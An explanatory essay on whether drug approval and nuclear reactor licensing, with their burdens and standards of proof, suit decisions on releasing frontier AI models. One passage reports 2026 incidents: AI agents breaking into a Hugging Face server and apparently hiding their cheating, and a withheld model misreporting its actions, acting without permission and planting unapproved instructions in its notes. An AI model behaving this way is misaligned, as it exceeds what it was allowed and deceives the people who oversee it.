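# Drug approval and nuclear licensing as models for deciding on AI releases

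## Who has to prove what before a risky product is sold

Under premarket licensing, a firm may not sell a product or run a plant until it has shown a regulator that the product or plant meets a safety standard. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this rule to new medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies it to power reactors. Many other products are sold without such a review. The seller decides when the product is ready, and a regulator who wants it taken off the market has to show that it does harm or poses a risk. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and senators have argued over whether the most capable AI models should need a licence too.

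Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the drug version "approval regulation". Under their definition, the regulator must both make the firm run tests and use the data to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling the product. Taxi licensing does not qualify if the city can refuse a licence without asking for an experiment. A rule that firms must test and report their results does not qualify either if nobody can then stop the sale.

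### Burden, default and standard

Arguments about licensing often run together three things that a legislature can choose separately.

The burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence and to persuade whoever makes the decision. The party that bears it loses if the evidence is missing or inconclusive. A law can split the two duties. For example, it may require a manufacturer to pay for tests and submit the results, but require the regulator to persuade a court that they show a danger. If the results are inconclusive, the regulator loses the case.

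The default outcome is what happens to the product if nobody proves anything, or if the regulator does nothing. It usually follows the burden of proof, so people treat the two as one, but they can differ when the regulator is slow. Suppose a firm must file safety tests and convince an agency, and may start selling if the agency has not replied within ninety days. The firm bears a real burden if the agency reads the file, but if the agency has too few staff to read it, the product goes on sale without review.

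The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. A lenient standard might accept one small study and an engineer's opinion, while a strict one would require repeated trials with comparison groups. American drug law requires "substantial evidence" that a medicine works, and reactor licensing requires "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, but these phrases mean little without knowing how regulators apply them. The standard can matter as much as the burden. In a post-market regime, firms sell without approval and the regulator must make the case for stopping them. If the regulator needs only modest grounds to do so, this regime may be stricter in practice than a licensing regime that accepts almost any study.

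Suppose a new floor varnish gives off a vapour that nobody has studied. No one is known to have fallen ill, but no one has checked. With no evidence either way, licensing keeps the varnish off the market because its maker cannot show that it is safe, whereas a post-market regime lets the maker sell it immediately because the regulator cannot show that it is harmful.

Now suppose the maker runs a small study and a few floor-layers report headaches, about as many as chance might produce. The varnish would still be off the market under licensing and on it under the post-market regime. Both regimes would allow the varnish if there were good proof that its vapour is harmless, and ban it if there were good proof that the vapour is toxic. So the choice of regime matters when the evidence is inconclusive, and the standards of proof determine how wide a range of evidence counts as inconclusive.

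The burden of proof also affects how long a product's safety stays uncertain. A maker has a stronger reason to settle the question if it cannot sell until it does. If it is already selling, a good result only lets it continue, while a bad one may end its sales. Fear of lawsuits and damage to its reputation still push it to test, sometimes strongly. Carpenter and Ezell make a similar point about drugs: the regulator probably sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would.

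In practice, regulators mix the two approaches over a product's life. Carpenter and Ezell describe how regulators, after approving a drug, may order further trials, collect reports of harm, demand new warnings on the label or take the drug off the market.

### Two ways of being wrong

Any regulator can let a harmful product through or keep a good one out, but licensing leans towards the second error and post-market regulation towards the first. If the varnish damages lungs, a post-market regulator will find out when floor-layers fall ill. If it is harmless and wears better than anything else on sale, licensing keeps it from buyers until the tests are done, or for good if the maker cannot afford them. With medicines both errors can kill, because a toxic drug poisons the people who take it and patients can die waiting for a useful one to be approved.

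How strict the standard should be depends on what each error costs, and a little arithmetic makes the dependence exact. Let *p* be the probability that the product is harmful, *H* the loss if a harmful product goes on sale, and *B* the loss if a good one stays off. Selling carries an expected loss of *p* × *H*. Withholding carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*. Selling is the better choice when

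*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

If selling a harmful product would be as bad as withholding a good one, the product should go on sale whenever it is more likely to be good than harmful. If selling a harmful product would be nineteen times as bad, the probability of harm has to be below one in twenty. Strict proof of safety therefore makes sense when wrongly approving a product would be far worse than wrongly rejecting one, and this reasoning does not in itself favour regulators or firms.

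The formula has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, it treats each choice as final, when a regulator can often wait for more evidence and a shop can usually take a varnish back. But nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded its files. Second, the formula needs a value for *p*, and without a record of similar products, one reviewer may honestly say one in a hundred and another two in five. With the stakes in the example above, the first would allow the sale and the second would forbid it. If they cannot agree, the burden of proof decides whether the product is sold.

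### Frontier models and thin evidence

The AI models at issue here, such as those behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, are programs whose behaviour comes mostly from training on enormous amounts of text and other data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so the label moves to newer models as the field advances. Carpenter and Ezell add that such models usually cost more to develop, have "dual-use" capabilities (the same skill may help a security engineer or a burglar) and carry risks for society as well as for the user.

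A developer releases a model when it makes the model available outside the company, whether to a few selected customers, to the public or as files anyone can download. The law on release varies from place to place. In the United States, according to Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*, companies currently decide for themselves whether a product is ready and has passed their internal safety benchmarks.

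Some of the danger comes from people who use a capable model to do harm, and some comes from the model itself. There were examples in 2026 of misalignment, which is a model's pursuit of aims or behaviour that its developers did not intend. *'Same as pharma'*, in Financial Express, reports that a group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) hacked into a server while working on a task for OpenAI. The server belonged to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also appeared to work on ways to hide that they had cheated. Around the start of October, OpenAI held back a new model for related reasons. Entrepreneur reports that the model misrepresented its own actions more often than earlier products and at times acted without the user's permission. During training, it sometimes slipped unapproved instructions into notes that summarised its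 work, and in one note it wrote that it was "freed" and answered to no one. OpenAI called this behaviour extremely rare.

A finding that a behaviour is "extremely rare" is hard to use in a release decision. A few thousand test runs can easily miss behaviour that occurs in one session out of a hundred thousand, and a popular product would then produce it every day. Drug reviewers have an easier task. Carpenter and Ezell point out that they mostly know where to look: many medicines strain the liver, researchers have long had ways to measure the damage, and trials turn up enough cases for ordinary statistics to work. For frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell see "Knightian uncertainty", the economists' term for when nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.

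A general AI model is harder to prove safe before release than a varnish, which does not gain new abilities after sale. Libnanews observes in a commentary on drug-style approval that a general model may receive new tools after release and serve very different tasks. A favourable result under one set of conditions therefore does not cover the rest.

Suppose a developer has tested a model for months and cannot show that it is safe, and nobody outside the company can show that it is dangerous. Releasing the model puts the burden of proof on the public, while holding it back puts the burden on the developer. One compromise is to release it to a small group of users while testing continues, but someone still has to decide what ends the trial period and who must provide the evidence.

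The argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it knows the model best, profits from it, and may be about to do something irreversible. But a general-purpose model has no finite list of uses to check, and if no developer could ever meet the standard, a licensing law would amount to a ban. Much of the disagreement is about whether a standard exists that only careful developers could meet.

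### Why drugs and reactors

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, compared AI to drugs at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023. He told the senators that AI has benefits but that "we don't yet know whether they will outweigh the risks" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Fox News' *Altman discusses his 'greatest fears' for AI at Senate hearing* reports that when Senator John Kennedy pressed him for details, Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before widespread deployment, and for a new agency that could monitor systems in use and recall flawed ones. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also favored some check before release, and suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capability. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI instead of rules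 for the technology.

Marcus went further in his written answers the following month. *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023) proposed an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment, with something analogous to clinical trials. A company would have to present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data or further safeguards. Small research deployments would need little more than registration. The proposal gives the company the duty to produce evidence but does not set a standard of proof. One reason he gave why setting one would be hard is that current systems are opaque and nobody can predict precisely what they will do. At a later public event in Seattle, which GeekWire covered, he named the Federal Aviation Administration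 as another possible model.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped found modern AI, made the drug comparison in October 2026 on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. He said that nobody may simply invent a drug and put it on the market. The maker first has to convince the FDA, which he roughly estimated takes a billion dollars' worth of work. Entrepreneur quotes him as calling this "the very least we should have for AI". He had just attended a closed-door Senate briefing where, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), the idea of requiring proof before sale had come up. Huxiu describes the proposal as shifting the duty to prove safety from society to the developer. Hinton thinks halting AI is neither possible nor desirable.

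In an interview with the Guardian on 3 November, he said companies should have to give "very good statistical evidence to an independent authority" that a model does more good than harm before they release it. Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* quotes the passage and describes it as a call for a federal agency, while Libnanews describes an international one. In the quoted passage, he asks only that the authority be independent. His proposal puts the burden of proof on the company, makes no release the default, and at least outlines a standard.

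They also change what the company has to prove. In October the company had to show that its product was safe, and in November that it did more good than harm. A model with serious risks could pass the November test if it did enough good, but might fail the October test no matter how useful it was.

Hinton cited thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, as an example of the wrong approach. He said it taught people that "releasing and then suing them isn't the right way to do it". The case is a fair example of a harmful product reaching the market, but it doesn't show how often licensing keeps a good one out. Carpenter and Ezell, who take no position on whether drug approval is optimal even for drugs, complain that most discussion of an FDA for AI has relied on "vague metaphors".

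Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* reports that, in the same Guardian interview, Hinton likened the Hugging Face break-in to the partial accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. It says he expected something on the scale of Chernobyl by the end of 2027, meaning an AI attack that blacks out a power system or an incident that paralyses finance for a week. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, describes such an incident only as something that could happen. Hinton's point was about what it takes to make people pay attention, and it doesn't support copying reactor licensing.

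The better reason to look at reactors is the kind of evidence their regulator works with. Drug reviewers can count side effects across many patients. Nobody can run a trial of core meltdowns, so a reactor's licence rests largely on engineering analysis of accidents that have not happened. Frontier AI has both kinds of risk. Cases of bad medical advice from a chatbot can be counted, much as side effects are, but a developer that wants to show its model will never help bring down a power grid has no such cases to count and will have to rely more on analysis, as a reactor builder does.

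## How a new drug is approved in the United States

American companies have had to show that a new drug is safe before selling it since 1938, when Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Reform bills had stalled for years, but they quickly gained support after Elixir Sulfanilamide, an untested liquid medicine for infections, killed more than 100 people in 1937. Under the Act, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened, so a company could sell a drug without FDA's explicit approval.

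The Act did not require proof that a drug worked. The FDA sometimes asked for it anyway when a company claimed to treat a deadly disease that already had an effective treatment. The agency reasoned that a worthless drug is unsafe if patients take it instead of one that works.

### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

The German firm Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide as a sedative in 1956. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it was soon on sale in more than 40 countries. On 12 September 1960, its American licensee, the William S. Merrell Company, applied to sell it in the United States as Kevadon. The FDA assigned the file to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had just joined the agency. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), it was the second application she had reviewed, and her supervisors gave it to her because they thought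 sleeping pills would be easy to review.

Kelsey found little clinical evidence in the file and no adequate data on the effects of long-term use. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that Merrell relied on anecdotal testimony instead of clinical data. The company regarded approval as a formality, and one of its executives, Joseph Murray, pressed her with phone calls, letters and visits.

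Merrell could have started selling the drug if Kelsey had let 60 days pass without responding. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she wrote to the company that its application was incomplete, which neither approved nor rejected it but restarted the 60-day period. In WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), FDA historian John Swann says this happened several times because she kept asking for evidence.

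By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked thalidomide to clusters of phocomelia, a birth defect in which hands grow directly from the shoulders and feet from the hips. There were eventually thousands of cases worldwide. Merrell never got its approval, but it had already distributed Kevadon to nearly 20,000 American patients, some of them pregnant, without the FDA's knowledge. The agency later identified 17 American cases. The 1938 Act controlled the sale of drugs much more tightly than the distribution of unapproved drugs for "investigation".

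Kelsey first refused to let the application through because the evidence of safety was poor. Nobody had yet told her that thalidomide caused birth defects. If the FDA had needed evidence of harm to stop the drug, it would have had to wait until babies were born with those defects. But the result also depended on Kelsey continuing to write letters. A busier or more obliging reviewer could have let the deadline pass, and the law would have treated that as approval.

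### What changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959, mainly about prices and patents. Congress dropped his price controls, but the thalidomide scare helped the rest of his bill pass as the Kefauver–Harris Amendments in October 1962.

The 1962 Kefauver-Harris Amendments ended automatic approval. A drug could not go on sale until the FDA approved it, and the agency had 180 days to decide, or longer if the review required it. The amendments also required substantial evidence that the drug worked. Kevadon (thalidomide) had reached patients through clinical trials, so the amendments increased FDA oversight of trials and required participants' informed consent, with some exceptions. Manufacturers had to keep records of harm caused by their drugs and report it promptly.

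Companies already had to prove that a drug was safe before selling it when Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* calls proof of safety the "existing requirement" to which Congress added proof of effectiveness. When Kelsey arrived at the FDA in 1960, reviewing applications for evidence of safety was already a medical officer's main duty, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. People often mistakenly date the safety requirement to 1962 too. EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*, for example, credits the amendments with making companies demonstrate both safety and effectiveness before approval.

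The error obscures the flaw in the old law. From 1938, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, but it could sell the drug if the FDA did not object in time. Congress changed that default in 1962, after the near miss with thalidomide.

### From animals to people

A company begins with laboratory and animal studies, which suggest a starting dose and show which organs the drug may damage. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA an investigational new drug application with those results, a description of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial.

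Unlike a sale, a trial does not need the FDA's explicit approval. Under section 505 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, published in the U.S. Code as *New drugs*, the trial may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency orders a "clinical hold". Drugs could once go on sale in the same way if the agency did not act. The FDA can impose a hold if the trial would expose participants to an unreasonable risk. Its regulations also allow one if the application lacks the information needed to judge the risk, so the company still has to supply evidence.

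The different default makes sense because less is at stake. A first trial usually involves a few dozen people who have consented and whom doctors are watching. An ethics board must also approve the trial, and the FDA can stop it at any time. A mistake may injure or kill a volunteer, but the drug is not yet on sale to the public. Holding back every first trial until the FDA approved it would also hold up the evidence that later decisions depend on.

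The FDA wants to make this stage faster. Its *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) describes a proposed pilot programme in which companies would prepare their first applications with academic medical centres or other research institutions and submit them piece by piece. The agency hopes this would improve applications and so reduce the number of holds.

Human testing then usually goes through three phases. Phase 1 typically enrols 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and mostly studies dose, side effects and how the body absorbs and clears the drug. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients with the disease take the drug, which gives the first real indication of whether it works and at what dose. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The trials a company mainly relies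 on to win approval are called pivotal trials, and they are usually phase 3.

The company files its plans for each phase, and the FDA can object, but the company does not need a new licence to move from one phase to the next. The FDA's influence comes mainly from deciding what evidence it will accept at the end. A company that ignores its advice on the design of a phase 3 trial may spend several years and a great deal of money on the trial, and then find that the FDA will not accept it as evidence for approval.

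### Review, refusal and appeal

To sell the drug, the company files a new drug application. It must include full reports of the safety and effectiveness studies, along with the drug's composition, the manufacturing method and the proposed label. For vaccines, antibodies and other products made from living things, the company files a biologics licence application instead. FDA physicians, statisticians and chemists review the data, often rerunning the company's analyses, and inspectors may visit factories and trial sites.

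The 180-day period from 1962 is still in the law, but in practice the FDA follows a different timetable. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies have paid fees towards the cost of review, and in return the FDA has committed to goals for how long reviews take. The current goals are ten months for a standard application and six for a priority one. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the count starts after an initial 60-day check that the file is complete. Missing a goal embarrasses the agency and costs the company sales, but the drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

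In difficult cases, the FDA may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the data in public and usually vote. The agency often follows their advice but does not have to.

Under section 505(d), as quoted in OpenJurist's *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, the FDA must refuse to approve a drug if the company's studies do not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether it is safe, if the results show it to be unsafe or "do not show that such drug is safe", or if the agency has "insufficient information" to decide. Only a refusal because the results show the drug to be unsafe requires evidence of harm. Withdrawing a drug that is already on sale requires more evidence. Under section 505(e), as given in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the FDA can withdraw a drug on safety grounds if data "show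 that such drug is unsafe". It can also do so without proving harm if new evidence, read together with the old, leaves the drug no longer shown to be safe.

The FDA rarely refuses an application by formal order under section 505(d). It first sends the company a "complete response letter", which lists what is wrong with the application. The company can fix the problems and resubmit, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA*, the current regulation, provides for a hearing on whether the FDA has grounds for denying approval. If the agency then issues a formal refusal, the company can go to a federal court of appeals, which has to accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. In court, "substantial evidence" has its ordinary meaning in administrative law, roughly the amount that could satisfy a reasonable person, so the FDA needs much less evidence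 to defend a refusal than the company needs to win approval.

The FDA recently refused a lung cancer drug whose evidence was inconclusive. Summit Therapeutics had applied to sell ivonescimab for patients whose tumours carry a mutation in the EGFR gene and who had already had other treatment. The drug held the cancer back for longer, but any gain in survival was not statistically significant. According to BioSpace's *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design*, an opinion piece, the FDA weighed the modest delay in the disease against the added toxicity. It also questioned whether the result applied to American patients, since 93% of the events in the main analysis had occurred in China, and recommended a new trial in several regions. The FDA had not shown that the drug did more harm than good, and it did not need to in order to refuse approval.

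### How much evidence is enough

Substantial evidence of effectiveness means evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by qualified experts. Experts must be able to fairly conclude from it that the drug does what its label claims. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026) gives the full definition. A well-controlled trial compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. Usually patients are assigned to treatments at random, neither they nor their doctors know which treatment they are getting, and the researchers choose their analysis before they see the results. Without these precautions, a drug can look effective because healthier people took it, or because the company chose the most favorable measure after seeing the results.

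For decades the FDA generally read the plural "investigations" as a call for two such trials. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) gives the statistical reason. If a drug does nothing, a single trial has, by the usual convention, a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that two independent trials both show one is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000.

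Those figures are for drugs that do nothing. The number of useless drugs that get through also depends on how many enter the trials, and requiring a second trial keeps out some drugs that work. Suppose half of 1,000 candidate drugs are useless, and each trial has a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. If one successful trial is enough, 450 good drugs pass, along with about 12 useless ones. If companies need two successes in two trials, 405 good drugs pass and probably none of the useless ones. The second trial therefore keeps out about 12 useless drugs and 45 good ones. The true numbers would differ, because companies can repeat a failed trial and reviewers look at more than whether a trial succeeded, but there is still a trade-off between keeping bad products out and letting good ones in.

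Congress loosened the two-trial custom in 1997, when it allowed the FDA to accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which could come from the biology of the drug, a related disease, other drugs in the same class or patient records. Single trials became common well before anyone announced a change. BioPharma Dive (2026) reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market with one pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, catalogued the studies behind every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that, from 2017, approvals most often rested on one study. He thinks this may speed up access but worries about the strength of the evidence on both safety and effectiveness.

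In February 2026 Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, then its head of vaccines and biologics, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency's default would be one trial instead of two. They argued that the two-trial custom suited a time when scientists knew much less biology. They also argued that two trials with a poor comparison group or a dubious measure of success can mislead as badly as one, and that reviewers could put more effort into getting a single trial right. A second trial may also cost between $30 million and $150 million. The FDA could still ask for more trials, for instance when a drug's mechanism is vague or when the trial measures a short-term or indirect outcome.

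It is less clear that this became FDA policy. Prasad left in April and Makary in May, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). In June the agency published a revised draft of its guidance on the subject. The FDA's announcement of the draft, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), described one trial with confirmatory evidence as a route open to programmes "across disease areas". The draft did not make a single trial the default, but the order of its contents suggests a move in that direction. The 2019 draft began with two trials and then turned to one trial with support, while the 2026 draft starts with one trial plus confirmatory evidence and puts "more than one" second. The guidance is not binding, and in August the FDA still listed it as a draft that was not for implementation.

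Mondaq reports that the acting commissioner wrote a letter shortly after the draft came out, saying that the agency's policy can be found in its guidance database. The commissioner added that an earlier article by the same two authors had not communicated FDA policy. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, has said that one good late-stage trial with confirmatory evidence will "generally be sufficient" in many cases.

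In *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter raises the concern that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify running only one. The statute has not changed, and a company still cannot sell a drug without approval. But within a licensing regime, officials can change who has to justify what on many smaller questions without Congress. An AI licensing law that asked for "adequate" testing would give officials similar discretion.

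### Some evidence after approval

For serious diseases, the FDA can grant accelerated approval. The company shows that the drug improves a surrogate, a measurement such as tumour size or virus level that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It also runs trials to confirm the benefit, often after sales begin. One success is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts. Prasad and Makary point out that deaths from the disease later fell enough for the drop to show up in national cancer statistics.

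Under this pathway, some of the evidence that a drug works arrives after it goes on sale, so for a time patients rely on a prediction that it will help them. If the confirmatory trial fails, the FDA has to get the drug off the market against the wishes of the company selling it and often of patients who believe in it. In recent years Congress has let the FDA require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval, which reduces the company's temptation to delay a trial that could hurt its sales.

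### Safe for what?

Section 505(d) refers to safety under the conditions of use in the proposed label, so the FDA decides whether a drug's benefit outweighs its risk for particular patients with a particular condition at a particular dose, rather than whether the drug is safe in general. A chemotherapy drug that causes hair loss and damages bone marrow may be well worth approving for advanced cancer, but it would not be approved for headaches.

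In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful skin complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. It later became a treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The drug was chemically the same as in 1960, but there were now trials, a defined group of patients with few alternatives, and a known danger that doctors could guard against.

Once a drug is on sale, doctors may legally prescribe it for uses that the FDA has not reviewed, and they often do. Approval controls what the company may claim more than how doctors use the drug. Even so, the stated use gives reviewers a specific purpose for which to weigh the drug's benefits and harms. Hinton's November proposal for AI, that a company should show more good than harm, is closer to drug law than his October one, but it leaves out the stated use that reviewers need to make that comparison.

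### What 1,500 patients can show

Trials are designed mainly to show that a drug works, and they are much worse at detecting rare harms.

Suppose *n* patients take a drug and none of them suffers a certain injury. The true rate of injury, *p*, could be zero, or the patients could have been lucky. If it is *p*, the chance that all *n* escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance at 5%:

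(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If a drug injures none of 300 patients, researchers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it injures fewer than 1 in 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

How many patients do companies have to expose? The usual reference is E1, a 1994 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and industry agree on technical standards. It deals with drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. It expects about 1,500 people to have taken the drug in all, of whom 300 to 600 should have taken it for six months and at least 100 for a year. Applying the rule to those numbers gives these limits:

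| People who took the drug without the injury | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 (for a year) | 3 in 100 |
| 300 (for six months) | 1 in 100 |
| 1,500 (for any length of time) | 1 in 500 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The last row is there for comparison. Few drugs have 30,000 patients behind them at approval.

If a million people then take the drug, a rate of 1 in 500 would mean 2,000 injuries. That is the worst case compatible with the data, and the real rate may well be zero. But if a drug injures one patient in 5,000, there is about a 74% chance that a database of 1,500 people contains no case. Reviewers would usually see no injuries, yet a million users would suffer about 200. That is a good part of why the law makes companies report harm after approval.

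The rule can also make a drug look safer than it is, because it assumes that someone would recognise the injury as the drug's effect. If a drug raises the risk of heart attacks in older patients, among whom they are already common, nobody can detect the increase without a large comparison group. The rule also assumes that the people in the trials resemble those who will take the drug. The danger of thalidomide lay in taking it during a few weeks of early pregnancy, so a trial of 1,500 people with no pregnant women in it could not have detected that danger.

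Fewer pivotal trials may also mean fewer patients. If a drug is given to 750 people in one trial instead of 1,500 across two, an injury that none of them suffered could plausibly affect as many as 1 in 250 patients, rather than 1 in 500, however convincing the evidence that the drug works. When the FDA issued guidance on single-trial approvals in 2023, it treated safety as a separate question, noting that companies also had to consider what data they needed to demonstrate it. The June 2026 draft ends with a section on safety considerations. It is hard to predict whether reviewers will insist on enough patients to assess safety when one trial has already proved the benefit.

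When the FDA finds that a company has shown its drug to be safe, the finding means that the company looked for harm by reasonable methods and that any harm it found, or could have missed, seems acceptable given the drug's benefit for the stated use. The same calculation applies to rare misbehaviour by AI models. To show with 95% confidence that a model does something less than once in 100,000 sessions, a developer would need about 300,000 sessions in which it never happens, and those sessions would have to resemble real use. Running 300,000 sessions costs much less than recruiting 300,000 patients, so making the sessions realistic is likely to be the harder part.

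### Drugs already on sale

Any new licensing law has to deal with products that people are already using. In 1962 these were the drugs that had reached the market since 1938 on proof of safety alone. About 4,000 were still on sale, and Congress authorised the FDA to find out whether they worked.

In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government on science, to review the effectiveness of drugs approved between 1938 and 1962. Thirty panels of six experts each reviewed the evidence companies had submitted on about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses, and finished in 1969. They found only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed, and rated 40% of the uses less than "effective". The FDA then acted on the findings through new analyses, further trials, hearings and court cases. This programme, the Drug Efficacy Study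 Implementation (DESI), was 98% complete by 1984. The FDA ultimately found that about a third of these drugs were ineffective.

"Ineffective" here means that no adequate evidence showed the drug worked. Some of those medicines may have had benefits that nobody had measured properly. Because companies had to prove that their drugs worked, the FDA did not have to distinguish these medicines from ones that had no benefit.

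Manufacturers fought this in court, and the most important ruling came in 1973 in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*. Hynson sold Lutrexin, which doctors gave to prevent miscarriage and premature labour, among other uses. The FDA moved to withdraw its approval without a hearing, arguing that the company had no adequate and well-controlled studies. The Supreme Court held that the agency could deny a hearing when a company's submission plainly fell short of the legal standard, and that doctors' favourable impressions of a drug could not make up for missing trials. But it found that Hynson had submitted enough to deserve a hearing.

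The same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided a companion case about products containing a citrus extract. Their maker, USV, had offered no controlled studies, and the Court rejected its argument that the drugs were exempt because they had been on the market before 1962.

In these cases the companies had to prove that products they had been selling for years were worth selling, and they lost if they could not. But by default the products stayed on sale, so a pill with no good evidence behind it could remain in pharmacies until the FDA had finished with the panels, hearings and lawsuits, which took more than twenty years for some drugs.

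## How a nuclear reactor is licensed in the United States

Building or running a nuclear power reactor in the United States requires a licence. Congress set this rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies, and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both licensing and promoting nuclear power. Critics thought the two jobs conflicted, and Congress moved licensing to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which began work in 1975.

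### What the company has to show

Under the Act, the applicant must supply enough technical information for the NRC to find that the reactor will give "adequate protection" to public health and safety, a phrase Congress never defined. Before a plant can run, eCFR's *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license* requires the NRC to find that the company has substantially completed the plant as the permit described it, and that there is "reasonable assurance" that the plant can operate without endangering the public. The NRC presumes that a plant that complies with its detailed regulations is adequately safe, so most arguments about a licence are about whether a design meets those regulations.

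Under the NRC's *§ 2.325 Burden of proof*, if somebody challenges the application at a hearing, the company has the burden of proof unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. In a related rule on spent fuel hearings, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.1117 Burden of proof* (2010), the NRC calls this burden the "risk of non-persuasion". Challengers have a smaller burden, which is to identify a specific dispute and support it with some facts or expert opinion before the judges will hear it.

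The judges decide by the preponderance of the evidence, so the company only has to persuade them that reasonable assurance more likely than not exists. There is no numerical threshold for reasonable assurance. In 2009 opponents of extending the licence of the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey argued that the phrase should mean 95% confidence, the level that drug statisticians normally use. The Commission rejected this and said that reasonable assurance depended on sound technical judgement and compliance with the regulations.

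The NRC can reject an application because the applicant has not met its burden of proof. In January 2022 it denied an application from Oklo, a start-up planning a small reactor in Idaho, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and the equipment that would deal with them. The agency had not found the design dangerous, and it told Oklo that it could apply again.

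### From construction permit to full power

The traditional route has two steps, a construction permit and then an operating licence. It is often called Part 50, after the part of the federal regulations that contains it.

The company first files a preliminary safety analysis report, which describes the site, the design, the accidents it has considered and any research it still has to do. NRC engineers check that the file is complete, then question the company, often for many months, and run some calculations of their own. They present their conclusions in a safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a group of outside experts, also reviews the application and advises the Commission in a public letter. The Commission does not have to follow this advice.

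The next step is a hearing, which section 189 of the Act requires for every power reactor's construction permit, even if nobody objects. In an uncontested case, the commissioners themselves usually question the staff and the company. If opponents raise an acceptable dispute, a licensing board of lawyers and technical experts hears it.

The NRC may grant a construction permit while some safety questions are still open if the company has described the main features of the design and has a research programme that should answer the questions before the plant is finished. The agency must also have reasonable assurance that a plant of this kind can run at the proposed site without undue risk.

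The NRC can permit construction before approving a reactor's design, as one of its most recent permits shows. TerraPower, a company Bill Gates founded, applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, and the Commission approved construction on 4 March 2026. According to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*, the commissioners found "no safety aspects that would preclude issuing the construction permit", but stressed that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design".

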